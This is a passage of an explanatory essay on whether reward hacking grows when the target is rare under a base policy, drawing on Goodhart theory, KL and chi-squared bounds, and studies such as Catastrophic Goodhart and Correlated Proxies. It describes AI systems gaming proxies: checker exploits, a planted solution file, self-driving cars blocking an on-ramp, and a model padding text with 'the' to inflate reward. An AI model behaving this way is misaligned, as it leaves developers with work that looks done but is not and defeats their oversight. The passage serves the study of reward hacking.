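# Does optimization pressure cause more reward hacking when the target lies far from the base distribution?

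## What the question means and which distances it involves

Reward hacking happens when an AI system earns a high score on the measure its developers train it on without doing what they want. The *true reward* is what they want, such as a correct proof or working code. They usually cannot measure it directly across millions of outputs, so they optimize a *proxy reward*, a score that they can compute and that mostly correlates with the true reward. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a research post from a company that trains models with reinforcement learning, describes the problem as a gap between the two rewards, in which training raises the proxy while the underlying ability stays flat or gets worse.

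As an everyday example, consider a school that wants its pupils to learn and rewards teachers whose classes score well on tests. A teacher can raise the scores by teaching or by changing the marks. Manheim and Garrabrant point out in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) that changing the marks adds nothing to learning and makes the scores useless as a measure of it. Suppose one class is two points short of its target and another is years behind. Changing the marks takes the same effort in both classes, but teaching takes more effort in the second, so one would expect more forgery there.

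Whether AI models follow this pattern is harder to say than it looks, because "far behind" can mean several things for a model.

### Policies, reward models and selection

For any prompt, a language model gives every possible output some probability. Researchers call this distribution over outputs a *policy*. The *base policy* is the model before the optimization under discussion, and it has often already had some training in following instructions.

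The best-known way of optimizing a language model against a proxy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's requests. They then collect people's preferences between outputs and train a reward model to predict those preferences. Finally, the language model generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The reward model is the proxy. For mathematics and code, developers often use a program that checks the result and returns 1 or 0. This program is also a proxy, because it can pass an output that does not solve the problem.

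*Best-of-n* sampling draws n outputs from the base policy, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. It needs no further training of the language model, but it also produces a new policy, because the kept outputs follow a new distribution tilted towards whatever the proxy scores highly. A larger n means more *optimization pressure*. In reinforcement learning, the pressure increases with more training steps or a weaker penalty for leaving the base policy.

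### Measuring how far a policy has moved

The usual measure of movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write π₀ for the base policy and π for the optimized one. Then

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average, over outputs y drawn from π, of log( π(y) / π₀(y) ).

KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If the new policy produces only a set of outputs that together made up one fifth of the base policy's output, and keeps their relative proportions, each becomes five times as likely and the KL divergence is log 5, or about 1.6 nats. Identical policies have a divergence of zero. Swapping π and π₀ generally changes the value, so KL divergence is not a distance in the mathematical sense. Lambert notes that practitioners call it one because it is easier to say.

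For best-of-n there is a standard formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Suppose all the base policy's outputs are ranked by proxy reward and each is given a position u between 0 and 1. A single draw has a uniformly distributed u. The highest of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and averaging the logarithm of that density gives the formula. The distance is 1.4 nats for n = 10, about 5.9 for n = 1,000, and about 10 for n = 60,000. It therefore grows slowly with n, since going from 1,000 to 60,000 samples adds only about four nats.

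Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound. It is close to the true value when every output is so improbable that the n draws rarely include the same one twice. In other cases it can be far too high. Their simplest example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. As n increases, the formula grows without limit, but the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, which is the value for always returning the good output.

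KL divergence also does not reliably measure how much optimization has changed a policy's reward or behavior. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, optimized the same kind of proxy with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n, and found that reinforcement learning used far more KL for a comparable effect. A policy can change in ways that add KL without affecting the proxy or the true reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal while adding very few nats. Gao et al. conclude that KL should not be used to compare amounts of optimization between methods. In an online discussion, the first author, writing as leogao, said the team had used it mostly because earlier work did.

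### Two ways a proxy goes wrong

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind it, two of which can arise from selection on an imperfect score alone.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus an independent random error. Outputs with a very high proxy score tend to be both good and lucky, so their true reward is lower than the score suggests. *Embedded Agency (2019)* gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best one. Gao and colleagues show that when the true reward and the error both follow normal distributions, each extra point of proxy brings, on average, Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(error)) points of true reward. If the two variances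 are equal, that is half a point. Because this fraction is always positive, selecting harder never lowers the expected true reward under these assumptions.

*Extremal* Goodhart is the case where the relation between proxy and goal changes in the region that selection reaches. This can happen because the designers fitted the proxy to too narrow a range of cases. It can also happen because the measurement fails at extremes, as a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it can bear. Or the relation being modeled may itself change. For example, the relation between height and wind speed changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, so a rule that is correct near the ground fails higher up. In language models, answer length is a plausible cause. If longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, the reward model may go on rewarding length far past the point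 where it helps. In this region, the true reward can fall while the proxy still rises. Researchers call that regime *overoptimization*, and the amount of optimization at which it begins is the *turning point*.

Regressional Goodhart occurs at any distance from the base policy, while extremal Goodhart depends on where the outputs end up. In experiments where the true reward first rose and then fell, Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart.

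### Four distances

*Distance travelled* is the KL divergence of the optimized policy from the base policy. It describes the outcome of optimization, so one can measure it only afterwards, though some methods, such as best-of-n, allow a bound beforehand.

*Target rarity* is how improbable genuine success is under the base policy, before any optimization starts. A model that solves a type of problem one time in five is close to the target, and a model that solves it one time in ten thousand is far away. Researchers can change target rarity without changing the loophole. *Reward Hacking Benchmark (2026)*, a set of tasks for models that use software tools, has standard and hard variants with the same exploits available in both, but a typical honest solution takes 12 tool calls in the standard variant and 23 in the hard one. This difference directly changes the amount of honest work, and only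 indirectly the probability of genuine success.

*Exploit rarity* is how improbable a reward hack is under the base policy. *Hack-Verifiable Environments (2026)* includes a test that varies exploit rarity while keeping the task the same. The researchers put a file containing the solution to a word puzzle on the computer the model was using. The file was easy to access at the easiest level and encrypted inside a dense tree of folders at the hardest. Prime Intellect built a training environment with separate settings for how often the hack occurs naturally and how difficult the task is.

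*Distance from the proxy's data* is how far the scored outputs lie from those on which developers trained or checked the proxy. Extremal Goodhart is about this distance. It often grows along with distance travelled, because developers tend to collect the proxy's training data from the base policy or something like it. But a reward model trained on another model's outputs may face unfamiliar outputs before optimization begins, and a policy can travel many nats towards outputs that the proxy's data covers well. Staying close to the data also doesn't fix two other sources of error that leogao lists for RLHF: the reward model may fail to capture its own data, and the data may fail to capture what people really wanted.

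### Three claims that could turn out false

With these distances apart, the question becomes at least three claims.

The travel claim is that the further a policy moves from the base policy, the more it hacks the reward. Policies that moved far without hacking would count against it, as would policies that moved equally far but hacked to very different degrees.

The rarity claim is that, at equal optimization pressure, reward hacking is more common when the target is rarer under the base distribution. One can test this by making honest success less likely, holding the exploit and the pressure fixed, and measuring the hacking rate. If the rate does not change, the claim is wrong.

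The ratio claim is that only the target's rarity relative to the exploit matters. Two tasks could have the same ratio of honest successes to exploits, even if both kinds of output are a thousand times rarer in one task. If the claim is true, hacks should make up the same share of high-scoring outputs in both tasks, so a difference would refute it.

A small example shows how easy it is to confuse these. In it, an output scores 1 if it is a correct answer or an exploit that the checker misses, and 0 otherwise. The table gives the share of exploits among outputs that score 1, and the least KL divergence a policy needs to score 1 every time.

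| Correct answers under the base policy | Exploits under the base policy | Exploits among outputs scoring 1 | KL cost of always scoring 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.6 nats |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 91% | 6.8 nats |
| 0.01% | 0.00005% | 0.5% | 9.2 nats |

Only the target's rarity changes between the top two rows. The exploit is no more common than before, yet hacks go from 0.5% to nearly all of what the score rewards. The distance the policy travels also rises, from 1.6 to 6.8 nats, but the bottom row shows that this isn't the cause. There the policy travels furthest of all, but the exploit is rarer by the same factor as the correct answer, and the share of hacks is back to 0.5%.

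The last column uses a result from *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026). Among all policies that always score 1, the one closest to the base policy is the base policy with every zero-scoring output removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up in proportion. Its KL divergence from the base policy is −log A, where A is the base policy's total probability of scoring 1, by whatever means. A is 0.201 in the top row and 0.0011 in the middle row. When success is rare, allowing some zero scores reduces the required divergence only a little. Scoring 1 in 90% of cases still requires at least 1.1 nats in the top row and 5.8 in the middle row.

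### Why selection and regularized training keep the ratio

Best-of-n with random tie-breaking does not change the share of exploits among high-scoring outputs. Each draw that scores 1 is an exploit with the same probability as a score-1 output of the base policy, 0.5% or 91%, and choosing among these draws at random favors neither kind. Changing n affects only the chance that at least one draw scores 1, which is 1 − (1 − A)ⁿ.

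Hacking as a share of *all* outputs therefore rises with n, up to a ceiling that the ratio sets. The ceiling is 0.5% in the top row and 91% in the middle row, where the rate climbs from 0.1% with a single draw to 9.5% with n = 100 and 61% with n = 1,000. So the travel claim holds within one task, up to that ceiling, but it fails across tasks even by this measure. With n = 10, the policy in the top row has moved 1.1 nats and exploits make up 0.44% of its outputs, while the policy in the middle row has moved only 0.015 nats and exploits make up 1.0%. The standard formula assigns 1.4 nats to both, so using it would obscure this difference.

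Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the same property at its optimum. The training objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base policy π₀, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The optimal policy gives each output y a probability proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β), where r(y) is the reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as a Bayesian update with the base policy as the prior. A correct answer and an exploit that both score 1 are multiplied by the same factor, exp(1/β), so the ratio of their probabilities is the same as under the base policy. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that this is true at any value of β, so loosening the penalty never makes the rarer of two equally rewarded outputs more likely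 relative to the other.

This argument depends heavily on the rewards being equal. Suppose the exploit scores 1 and a correct answer only 0.9, perhaps because the checker deducts something for style. In the top row, a correct answer starts out 200 times as likely as an exploit. Under the condition GX-Chen and colleagues derive, the two become equally likely when β is about 0.019, and the exploit is more likely at any lower β. They describe 0.001 as a commonly used value, at which a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds of an exploit over a correct answer by about 10⁴³. So when the penalty is light, an exploit with a slightly higher reward can dominate even where correct answers start out common.

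Real training is also limited to reinforcing the outputs it samples. In the middle row, two thousand samples from the base policy will probably include a couple of exploits and no correct answer, so training on them cannot reinforce correct answers. Such early luck can move the ratio away from its starting value, as it has in training experiments that made honest success rarer.

A real network also may not reach the optimum. Dymetman trained a toy model on three-symbol sequences, nine of which scored 1, and deliberately made the model too simple to represent the ideal solution. As the penalty weakened, the model put 97% of its probability on one of the nine, and eventually more than 99%, instead of spreading it over all nine in their original proportions. If the nine had included both correct answers and exploits, the share of exploits could have ended near zero or near 100%, depending on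 which sequence the model settled on.

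## Theory: when selecting on an imperfect score stops helping

A binary checker scores each output as a success or a failure, but a reward model gives graded scores, so an output can be fairly good and also somewhat overrated. An output's proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is its true reward and X is the error in its score. All three vary from output to output under the base policy. Whether selecting for high U keeps raising V depends on how V and X vary together.

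### Independent noise gives a shortfall but no turning point

When V and X are independent and normally distributed, each extra point of proxy reward U brings, on average, s = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)) points of true reward V, the share that Gao and colleagues give for regressional Goodhart. The covariance of V with U is Var(V), and the covariance of sU with U is s·Var(U), which is also Var(V). The difference V − sU is therefore uncorrelated with U, and because the two are jointly normal, they are independent. If V and X both have mean zero, this difference averages zero at every proxy score, so outputs with score U have an average true reward of sU.

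Any method that selects only on the score and raises the average proxy reward by g therefore raises the average true reward by s·g. The shortfall, (1 − s)·g, grows with g, but the true reward never starts to fall, however far the policy moves from the base distribution.

This result does not require normal distributions. The optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each output's probability by exp(U/β), which is exp(V/β) · exp(X/β). If X is independent of V and both exponentials have finite averages, the second factor does not change the distribution of V. The policy then has the same true reward as it would with a perfect proxy and the same β, and the error only adds KL divergence. The exact formula in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) also gives zero loss from an imperfect proxy when the error is independent, although the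 formula contains an exponential and the paper describes the loss as growing exponentially as the penalty weakens.

If the error is independent of the true reward, favoring higher scores also can't push the average true reward below the base policy's. At any fixed error, a higher score means a higher true reward, so a rule that favors higher scores favors higher true rewards at every value of the error, and therefore overall.

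Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, let the error X be correlated with the true reward V. If the two are jointly normal with covariance C, the real share of the gain is (Var(V) + C) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2C), which is still a constant. It can be negative if the error varies more than the true reward and tends to be high where the true reward is low. With Var(V) = 1, Var(X) = 4 and C = −1.5, each extra point of proxy reward lowers true reward by a quarter of a point. Because the share is constant, selection in this case does harm from the first step, and it never switches between helping and harming.

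They also prove that, among outputs scoring above a threshold, the correlation between proxy and true reward shrinks to zero as the threshold rises, even when the average true reward keeps growing. An evaluator who checked only this correlation could wrongly conclude that selection had stopped helping.

### What a distant target costs in KL divergence

Noise doesn't produce a turning point, but a distant target forces the policy to move away from the base policy. Suppose a reward r has standard deviation σ under the base policy and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. More precisely, suppose that for every t, the logarithm of the base policy's average of exp(t(r − mean)) is at most t²σ²/2. Statisticians call such a reward sub-Gaussian. Every bounded reward is sub-Gaussian for some σ, though that σ may exceed its standard deviation.

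A standard inequality then limits what any policy can gain. For a policy at KL divergence K from the base policy, and any t > 0,

t · (gain in average reward) ≤ K + log( base average of exp(t(r − mean)) ) ≤ K + t²σ²/2.

Dividing by t and choosing the best value, t = √(2K)/σ, gives

gain ≤ σ√(2K).

In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) proves this limit for both reinforcement learning and best-of-n. Mroueh points out that no algorithm can beat it, because it comes from the base policy's distribution of rewards.

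The bound also implies that raising the average reward by z standard deviations takes at least z²/2 nats. A noisy proxy raises this minimum. If the policy can select only on the score, and rewards and errors are normal and independent, the minimum becomes z²/(2s) nats.

| Average true reward, in standard deviations above the base average | Minimum KL with a perfect score | Minimum KL when half the score's variance is noise | Best-of-n with a perfect score |
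|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 nats | 9 nats | about 450 samples, 5.1 nats |
| 5 | 12.5 nats | 25 nats | about 2 million samples, 13.5 nats |

These distances are for reaching the target on average. If only outputs above the threshold count as success, the −log A formula applies instead, and for normally distributed rewards the minimum distance is 6.6 nats at 3 standard deviations above the mean and 15.1 nats at 5. In both cases, a rarer target requires moving further from the base distribution.

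Training usually needs more KL divergence than the theoretical minimum for a given reward gain. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive the exact trade-off between reward gain and KL divergence for any reward distribution. Under the optimal policy, log(π/π₀) is r/β minus a constant. Subtracting the average of this expression under π₀ from its average under π shows that the gain equals β times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. For normal rewards, the gain is σ√(2K). They also compared several methods with this limit on a summarization task and a safety task. Best-of-n stayed close to the limit for n up to 10,000, while the training methods PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short of it at every KL divergence tested.

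### Heavy-tailed errors

The square-root bound depends on the tails of the reward distribution. Mroueh shows that somewhat heavier tails add a term proportional to K to the bound, so reward can increase more per nat. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study even heavier tails.

They call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if P(X > x) · exp(tx) goes to infinity as x grows, for every t > 0, so the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed, while lognormal and power-law distributions are heavy-tailed.

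For a light-tailed reward, they show that a limited KL divergence from the base policy allows only a limited gain in reward, which shrinks to zero as the divergence does. For a heavy-tailed reward, some policy can exceed any given average reward, however large, while keeping its KL divergence below any given positive value, however small. If the proxy is heavy-tailed and the true reward is light-tailed, such policies reach arbitrarily high proxy reward while their true reward ends up no higher than the base policy's.

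One such policy behaves like the base policy, except that it produces outputs scoring above a high threshold t with probability c/t, for some constant c. These outputs add at least c to the average proxy reward, since each is worth at least t. If the base policy exceeds t with probability q(t), the KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · log(1/q(t)). With heavy tails, log(1/q(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t rises.

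Suppose the base policy exceeds a proxy reward of x with probability 1/x³, and take c = 10. At t = 1,000, the optimized policy produces extreme outputs 1% of the time, which raises the average proxy reward by about 15 with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the base policy. At t = 1,000,000, it produces them once in 100,000 outputs and gains about the same 15 points with a divergence of roughly 0.0003 nats. If the reward were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, a gain of 15 would require a divergence of at least 150 nats.

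This is a counterexample to the travel claim, at least if we measure hacking by the reward it gains rather than by the share of outputs that are hacked. Nearly all of the policy's gain in proxy reward comes from hacking, even though the policy has hardly moved from the base distribution. Because the move is so small, a cap on KL divergence would not prevent the hacking.

Kwa and colleagues also find this result when outputs are selected by keeping those that score above a threshold, rather than by staying close to the base policy. They assume that true reward V and error X are independent. If X has heavy tails and V's tails are sufficiently lighter, the average true reward of the kept outputs returns to the base average as the threshold rises, because a very high score is then far more likely to come from a very large error than from an excellent output. If X has tails lighter than any exponential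 and V has no upper limit, the average true reward grows without bound.

An appendix to *Catastrophic Goodhart* tests this in simulation, drawing the true reward V from a normal or a mildly heavy-tailed distribution with standard deviation 2, adding errors of several kinds, and applying best-of-n with n up to 65,536. With normal errors, the true reward rose throughout. With lognormal or Student-t errors of standard deviation 1, it rose and then fell. The decline began at around 100 to 1,000 samples, or 3.6 to 5.9 nats, in five of six combinations, and much later in the sixth. With an extremely heavy-tailed error, the true reward never rose much. Independent error can therefore create a turning point, provided its tails are heavy, but the true reward cannot fall below its average under the base distribution.

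#### Would this happen in practice?

One objection is that such hacks would be easy to notice. A policy normally has to sample some extreme outputs during training to learn to produce them, and a reward large enough to matter when only one output in 100,000 earns it would stand out in the training log. The exception would be a model that worked out how its reward is computed and produced such outputs without ever having been rewarded for them, but that scenario is much more specific and speculative.

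The true reward may be heavy-tailed too, as with profits from trading stocks. In that case a small KL divergence restricts neither the true reward nor the error, and almost any outcome is possible. Kwa and colleagues note that clipping such a reward would remove the danger, but also the incentive to take huge gains and losses into account.

The theorem also shows only that these policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a KL penalty would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence, possibly with real gains. They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed value. They argue that once the proxy reward is large, a policy can gain more by lowering the quality of its ordinary outputs and making its rare hacks more extreme.

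They showed that something like it can happen in training, though with an artificial error. They trained a one-billion-parameter language model against a reward model plus a heavy-tailed bonus that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. Halfway through training, the text was reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later the model filled its outputs with the word, and the proxy reward passed one billion. They note that clipping the reward would have prevented this. The argument also doesn't apply to a checker that returns only 0 or 1, because its reward is bounded.

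Kwa and colleagues examined whether the scores of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha, have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with both models, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by Llama 2 7B-chat. The Pythia-based model's scores on random tokens looked approximately normal, as did Starling's on the Llama texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous because of an outlier.

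Random samples rarely reach the far tail, so the paper also reports a search that changes tokens step by step to raise Starling's score. The best sequence it found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from Llama and raise the average score by only about 0.02 points. Heavy tails would allow a large gain in score with little divergence. A better search might still find sequences that exploit the reward model more, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed. But heavy tails seem unlikely to explain hacking of the reward models of the time.

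### Errors that depend on the true reward

Gao and colleagues observed a clear rise and fall in true reward. Light-tailed independent noise can't explain this, and apparently neither can the tails of open reward models. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the error depends on the true reward, so the outputs that a reward model overrates most may also tend to be bad. They also acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones.

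Under best-of-n, the expected true reward depends on the average true reward at each proxy score. A larger n shifts the selection to higher scores, so as n grows, the expected true reward follows a smoothed version of the relation between proxy score and average true reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) lists four possible shapes for the resulting curve: a steady rise, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and a steady fall. It calls the amount of optimization at the peak of the second shape the hacking threshold. The paper's theorem rules out all other shapes, but it needs the unstated condition that the average true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases.

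In a small example from Kwa and colleagues, a simple dependence between the score's error and the true reward creates a turning point. The true reward is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is exact for outputs more than one standard deviation from the mean and has a normal error with standard deviation 2 for the rest. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward, so the score is a decent proxy by the usual standards.

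If we keep only the outputs that score above 1, their average true reward is 0.74. With a threshold of 4, the average is only 0.32, because nearly all the outputs that score this high are mediocre ones with a lucky error. As the threshold rises further, the average slowly climbs back towards 1, because the best of the mediocre outputs need a slightly smaller error to pass. Kwa and colleagues state incorrectly that it tends to 0. The average therefore has both a peak and a trough, and it never grows without limit as it would with independent light-tailed noise.

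When the error depends on the true reward, selection can also push the true reward below its starting value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguished a weak Goodhart's law, where over-optimizing is useless, from a strong one, where it is harmful, and attributed the difference to the tails of the error. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a case in which large errors occur mainly on outputs with low true reward. The average true reward starts at 1 and falls towards 0, its lowest possible value, as selection becomes stricter, and lighter tails make it fall faster in this case. Predicting the damage therefore requires knowing which outputs the proxy overrates as well as the tails of the error.

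### How much travel the proxy's data can support

The results so far treat the proxy as fixed, but developers can improve it by collecting more preference data. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) study how much optimization a given amount of data can support. In their model, the true rewards of a large pool of possible outputs are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. For any given prompt, a fraction f of the pool is relevant. (They write p for this fraction, which is unrelated to A, the probability of success.) The data consist of M comparisons between pairs of outputs, chosen without knowledge of the prompt or the rewards.

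Whatever the policy does with these data, its gain in true reward is at most

σ√( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2fM) } ).

The K part is the square-root bound again. The other part comes from counting outputs. M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs, and the data contain no information about the rest, whose expected reward is the average. About 2fM of the compared outputs are relevant to a new prompt. Even a policy that knew their exact rewards could do no better than pick the best one, and the best of k normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log k) above the mean.

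The second half of the proof shows that a policy can come close to this limit. Comparing each pair among about √(2M) outputs once takes no more than M comparisons and gives their full ranking. For a new prompt, about f√(2M) of these outputs are relevant. The policy draws up to e^K of them at random and returns the one that ranks highest. This uses at most K nats, and when both K and f√(2M) are large, the gain is close to σ√(2 · min{K, log(f√(2M))}). Noisy labels change little in the limit, because ranking outputs by the share of comparisons they win averages out the noise.

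Since log √(2M) is half of log 2M, the two limits on the gain differ by a factor of about √2 when M is large. Both imply that the useful KL budget grows only logarithmically with the amount of data. 300,000 comparisons support a budget between 6.6 and 13.3 nats when f = 1, and between 2.0 and 8.7 nats when f = 0.01.

Combining this with the distance each gain requires shows how the minimum number of comparisons grows with the target's rarity. At f = 1, a gain of 3 standard deviations needs at least 45 comparisons, and a gain of 5 needs at least 134,000, about 3,000 times as many. The all-pairs construction would need far more, roughly 4,000 for the first gain and 36 billion for the second. A developer who aims for a much rarer level of quality without collecting far more data may therefore run out of information before reaching it.

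In this proof, extra KL divergence past a budget of about log M is useless but harmless, so the theory explains a plateau in true reward but not a decline. The proxy gives each output the expected true reward that the data justify. Under any policy, the average proxy score therefore equals the average true reward, and raising one cannot lower the other. An output that no comparison covers gets the average score, so optimization does not favor it.

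For the true reward to fall, the proxy has to be less accurate than the best estimate the data allow. A trained reward model extrapolates on unfamiliar outputs instead of falling back to the average, and selection favors outputs where it extrapolates too high. Mroueh derives a bound on the true reward with a subtracted term by assuming that overestimation increases as the policy moves away from the base policy. This assumption is plausible, but it takes for granted the increase that needs explaining.

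### A test of the data law

Aouad and colleagues tested how the achievable gain depends on M. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and had it label pairs of responses from a 4-billion-parameter language model. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. Each prompt had 300 pairs, so larger datasets covered more prompts. They then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest average true reward that each proxy reached at any n. They repeated this with the samples reweighted to imitate the optimal policy under a KL penalty.

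For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels and best-of-n, a straight line in √(log M), the predicted formula, explained 99.2% of the variance across ten training sizes. Lines in log M, √M and M explained 99.0%, 80.3% and 57.1% respectively. The predicted formula also fitted best for the two larger proxies. The result was less clear with noisy labels, a third of which differed from the noiseless ones. With these labels, log M fitted slightly better than √(log M) for the smallest proxy (95.4% against 95.1% under best-of-n), but the difference was not statistically significant.

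The experiment is good evidence that the gain from preference data grows about as slowly as a logarithm, and it clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M. It is weaker evidence for the square root in √(log M), which only goes from 2.5 to 3.6 between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and is almost a straight line in log M over that range. The fit is still encouraging because the theory assumes that true rewards are normally distributed, and they were visibly skewed in the four prompts the authors inspected.

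The fits also describe only the height of the peak in true reward. Aouad and colleagues did not fit the KL divergence at which the peak occurred for each proxy. Doing so would directly test their recommendation to set the KL budget in proportion to log(fM), and would show whether more data moves the peak to a higher KL divergence as slowly as the theory implies.

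## Theory: which measure of distance can guarantee improvement

A KL budget limits how far a policy can move on average. If the proxy's error is light-tailed, the budget also limits that error on the outputs the policy comes to prefer, but it doesn't in general. Developers rarely know how heavy the tails are. At best, they know the proxy's average accuracy on outputs from the base policy. Whether that average guarantees anything after optimization depends on how they measure the policy's movement.

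### What a small KL divergence can hide

KL divergence averages the logarithm of π(y)/π₀(y), so an output can become thousands of times as likely at little cost, provided it stays fairly rare. *Chi-squared divergence* averages the ratio itself:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = the average, over outputs y drawn from π, of π(y)/π₀(y), minus 1.

Suppose there are only two possible outcomes, and optimization makes one of them more likely.

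| Probability under the base policy | Probability after optimization | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 0.082 nats | 0.16 |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 0.082 nats | 100 |
| 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 nats | 100,000 |

The first two changes have the same KL divergence, although one modestly shifts probability between common outcomes and the other makes a very rare outcome ten thousand times as likely.

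The difference matters because a proxy can be badly wrong about a freak event and still look accurate. Suppose the proxy overrates the one-in-a-million outcome by 100 points and is otherwise exact. Its mean squared error under the base policy is only 0.01. After optimization, the outcome occurs 1% of the time, and the proxy overrates the policy by a full point on average. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a general limit:

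rise in average error ≤ √( variance of the error under π₀ × χ² ).

Here the limit is √(0.01 × 100) = 1, which equals the actual rise. Chi-squared divergence can therefore turn accuracy on the base policy's outputs into a guarantee about a different policy, whereas KL divergence can do this only with a further assumption about the tails of the error.

### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

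*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this idea. It defines a proxy as a score whose correlation ρ with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

One of their examples is a traffic simulation with some self-driving cars, in which the true reward is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. The two correlate as long as the cars drive like people. When optimized for speed, the self-driving cars block an on-ramp, so highway traffic flows freely while the cars behind them wait indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the correlation under the base policy did not reveal the problem.

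This definition counts only hacking that leaves the designer worse off. In the earlier checker example with 0.01% correct answers and 0.1% exploits, a policy that always passes and keeps the original ratio of correct answers to exploits is correct 9% of the time instead of 0.01%. By this definition the policy isn't hacking, even though all its other outputs are exploits.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true reward. With both gains in standard deviations under the base policy,

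gain in true reward ≥ ( gain in proxy reward − √(1 − ρ²) · √χ² ) / ρ.

To see why, suppose both rewards are rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. The proxy is then ρ times the true reward plus a remainder with variance 1 − ρ². By Cauchy–Schwarz, optimization can raise the average remainder by at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²). Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward, and dividing it by ρ converts it into units of true reward. The largest gain that the bound can guarantee increases with ρ, despite this division, because the proxy gain can't exceed √χ².

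In the checker example, ρ² is roughly the share of correct answers among the outputs that pass. If exploits stay at 0.1% while correct answers fall from 20% to 0.01%, ρ falls from above 0.99 to 0.30. But ρ stays above 0.99 if exploits become rarer by the same factor as correct answers. Both results fit the ratio claim.

#### How good the proxy has to be

For best-of-n, the chi-squared divergence is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) when ties are negligible. It grows about as fast as n/2, while KL divergence grows only logarithmically. If proxy scores are normally distributed, the bound guarantees an improvement only when the correlation exceeds the value in the last column.

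| n | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence | Average proxy gain, in standard deviations | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 nats | 4.3 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 3.6 nats | 49 | 2.5 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 nats | 499 | 3.2 | 0.99 |

The further the policy moves from the base distribution, the more accurate the proxy must be to guarantee improvement. But losing the guarantee doesn't mean that hacking will occur. If the proxy's error is independent normal noise and its correlation with the true reward is 0.7, choosing the best of 1,000 samples by proxy score raises the true reward by 2.3 standard deviations, while the bound would allow a loss of 18. The bound covers the worst possible error, and most errors are probably much less harmful.

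The theorem requires the base policy to give some probability to everything the new policy does. Language models formally meet this condition, since they normally give every token some probability. However, if a new policy always produced one text to which the base policy gave a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, the chi-squared divergence would be about e¹⁰⁰ and the bound would be useless. The correlation must also hold on the base policy's outputs. Developers would have to check this if they trained the reward model on another model's outputs.

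Even when all the conditions hold, the bound may not help find a better policy. For every ρ between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case where some policy improves both rewards but no policy makes the bound positive. In such a case, maximizing the bound avoids hacking only because it leaves the base policy unchanged.

#### Small changes in action, large changes in outcome

When an agent acts repeatedly, its actions affect which states it reaches later. The theorem therefore compares *occupancy measures*, the distributions of states and actions that the policies visit over time. The usual RLHF penalty instead compares action probabilities in each state.

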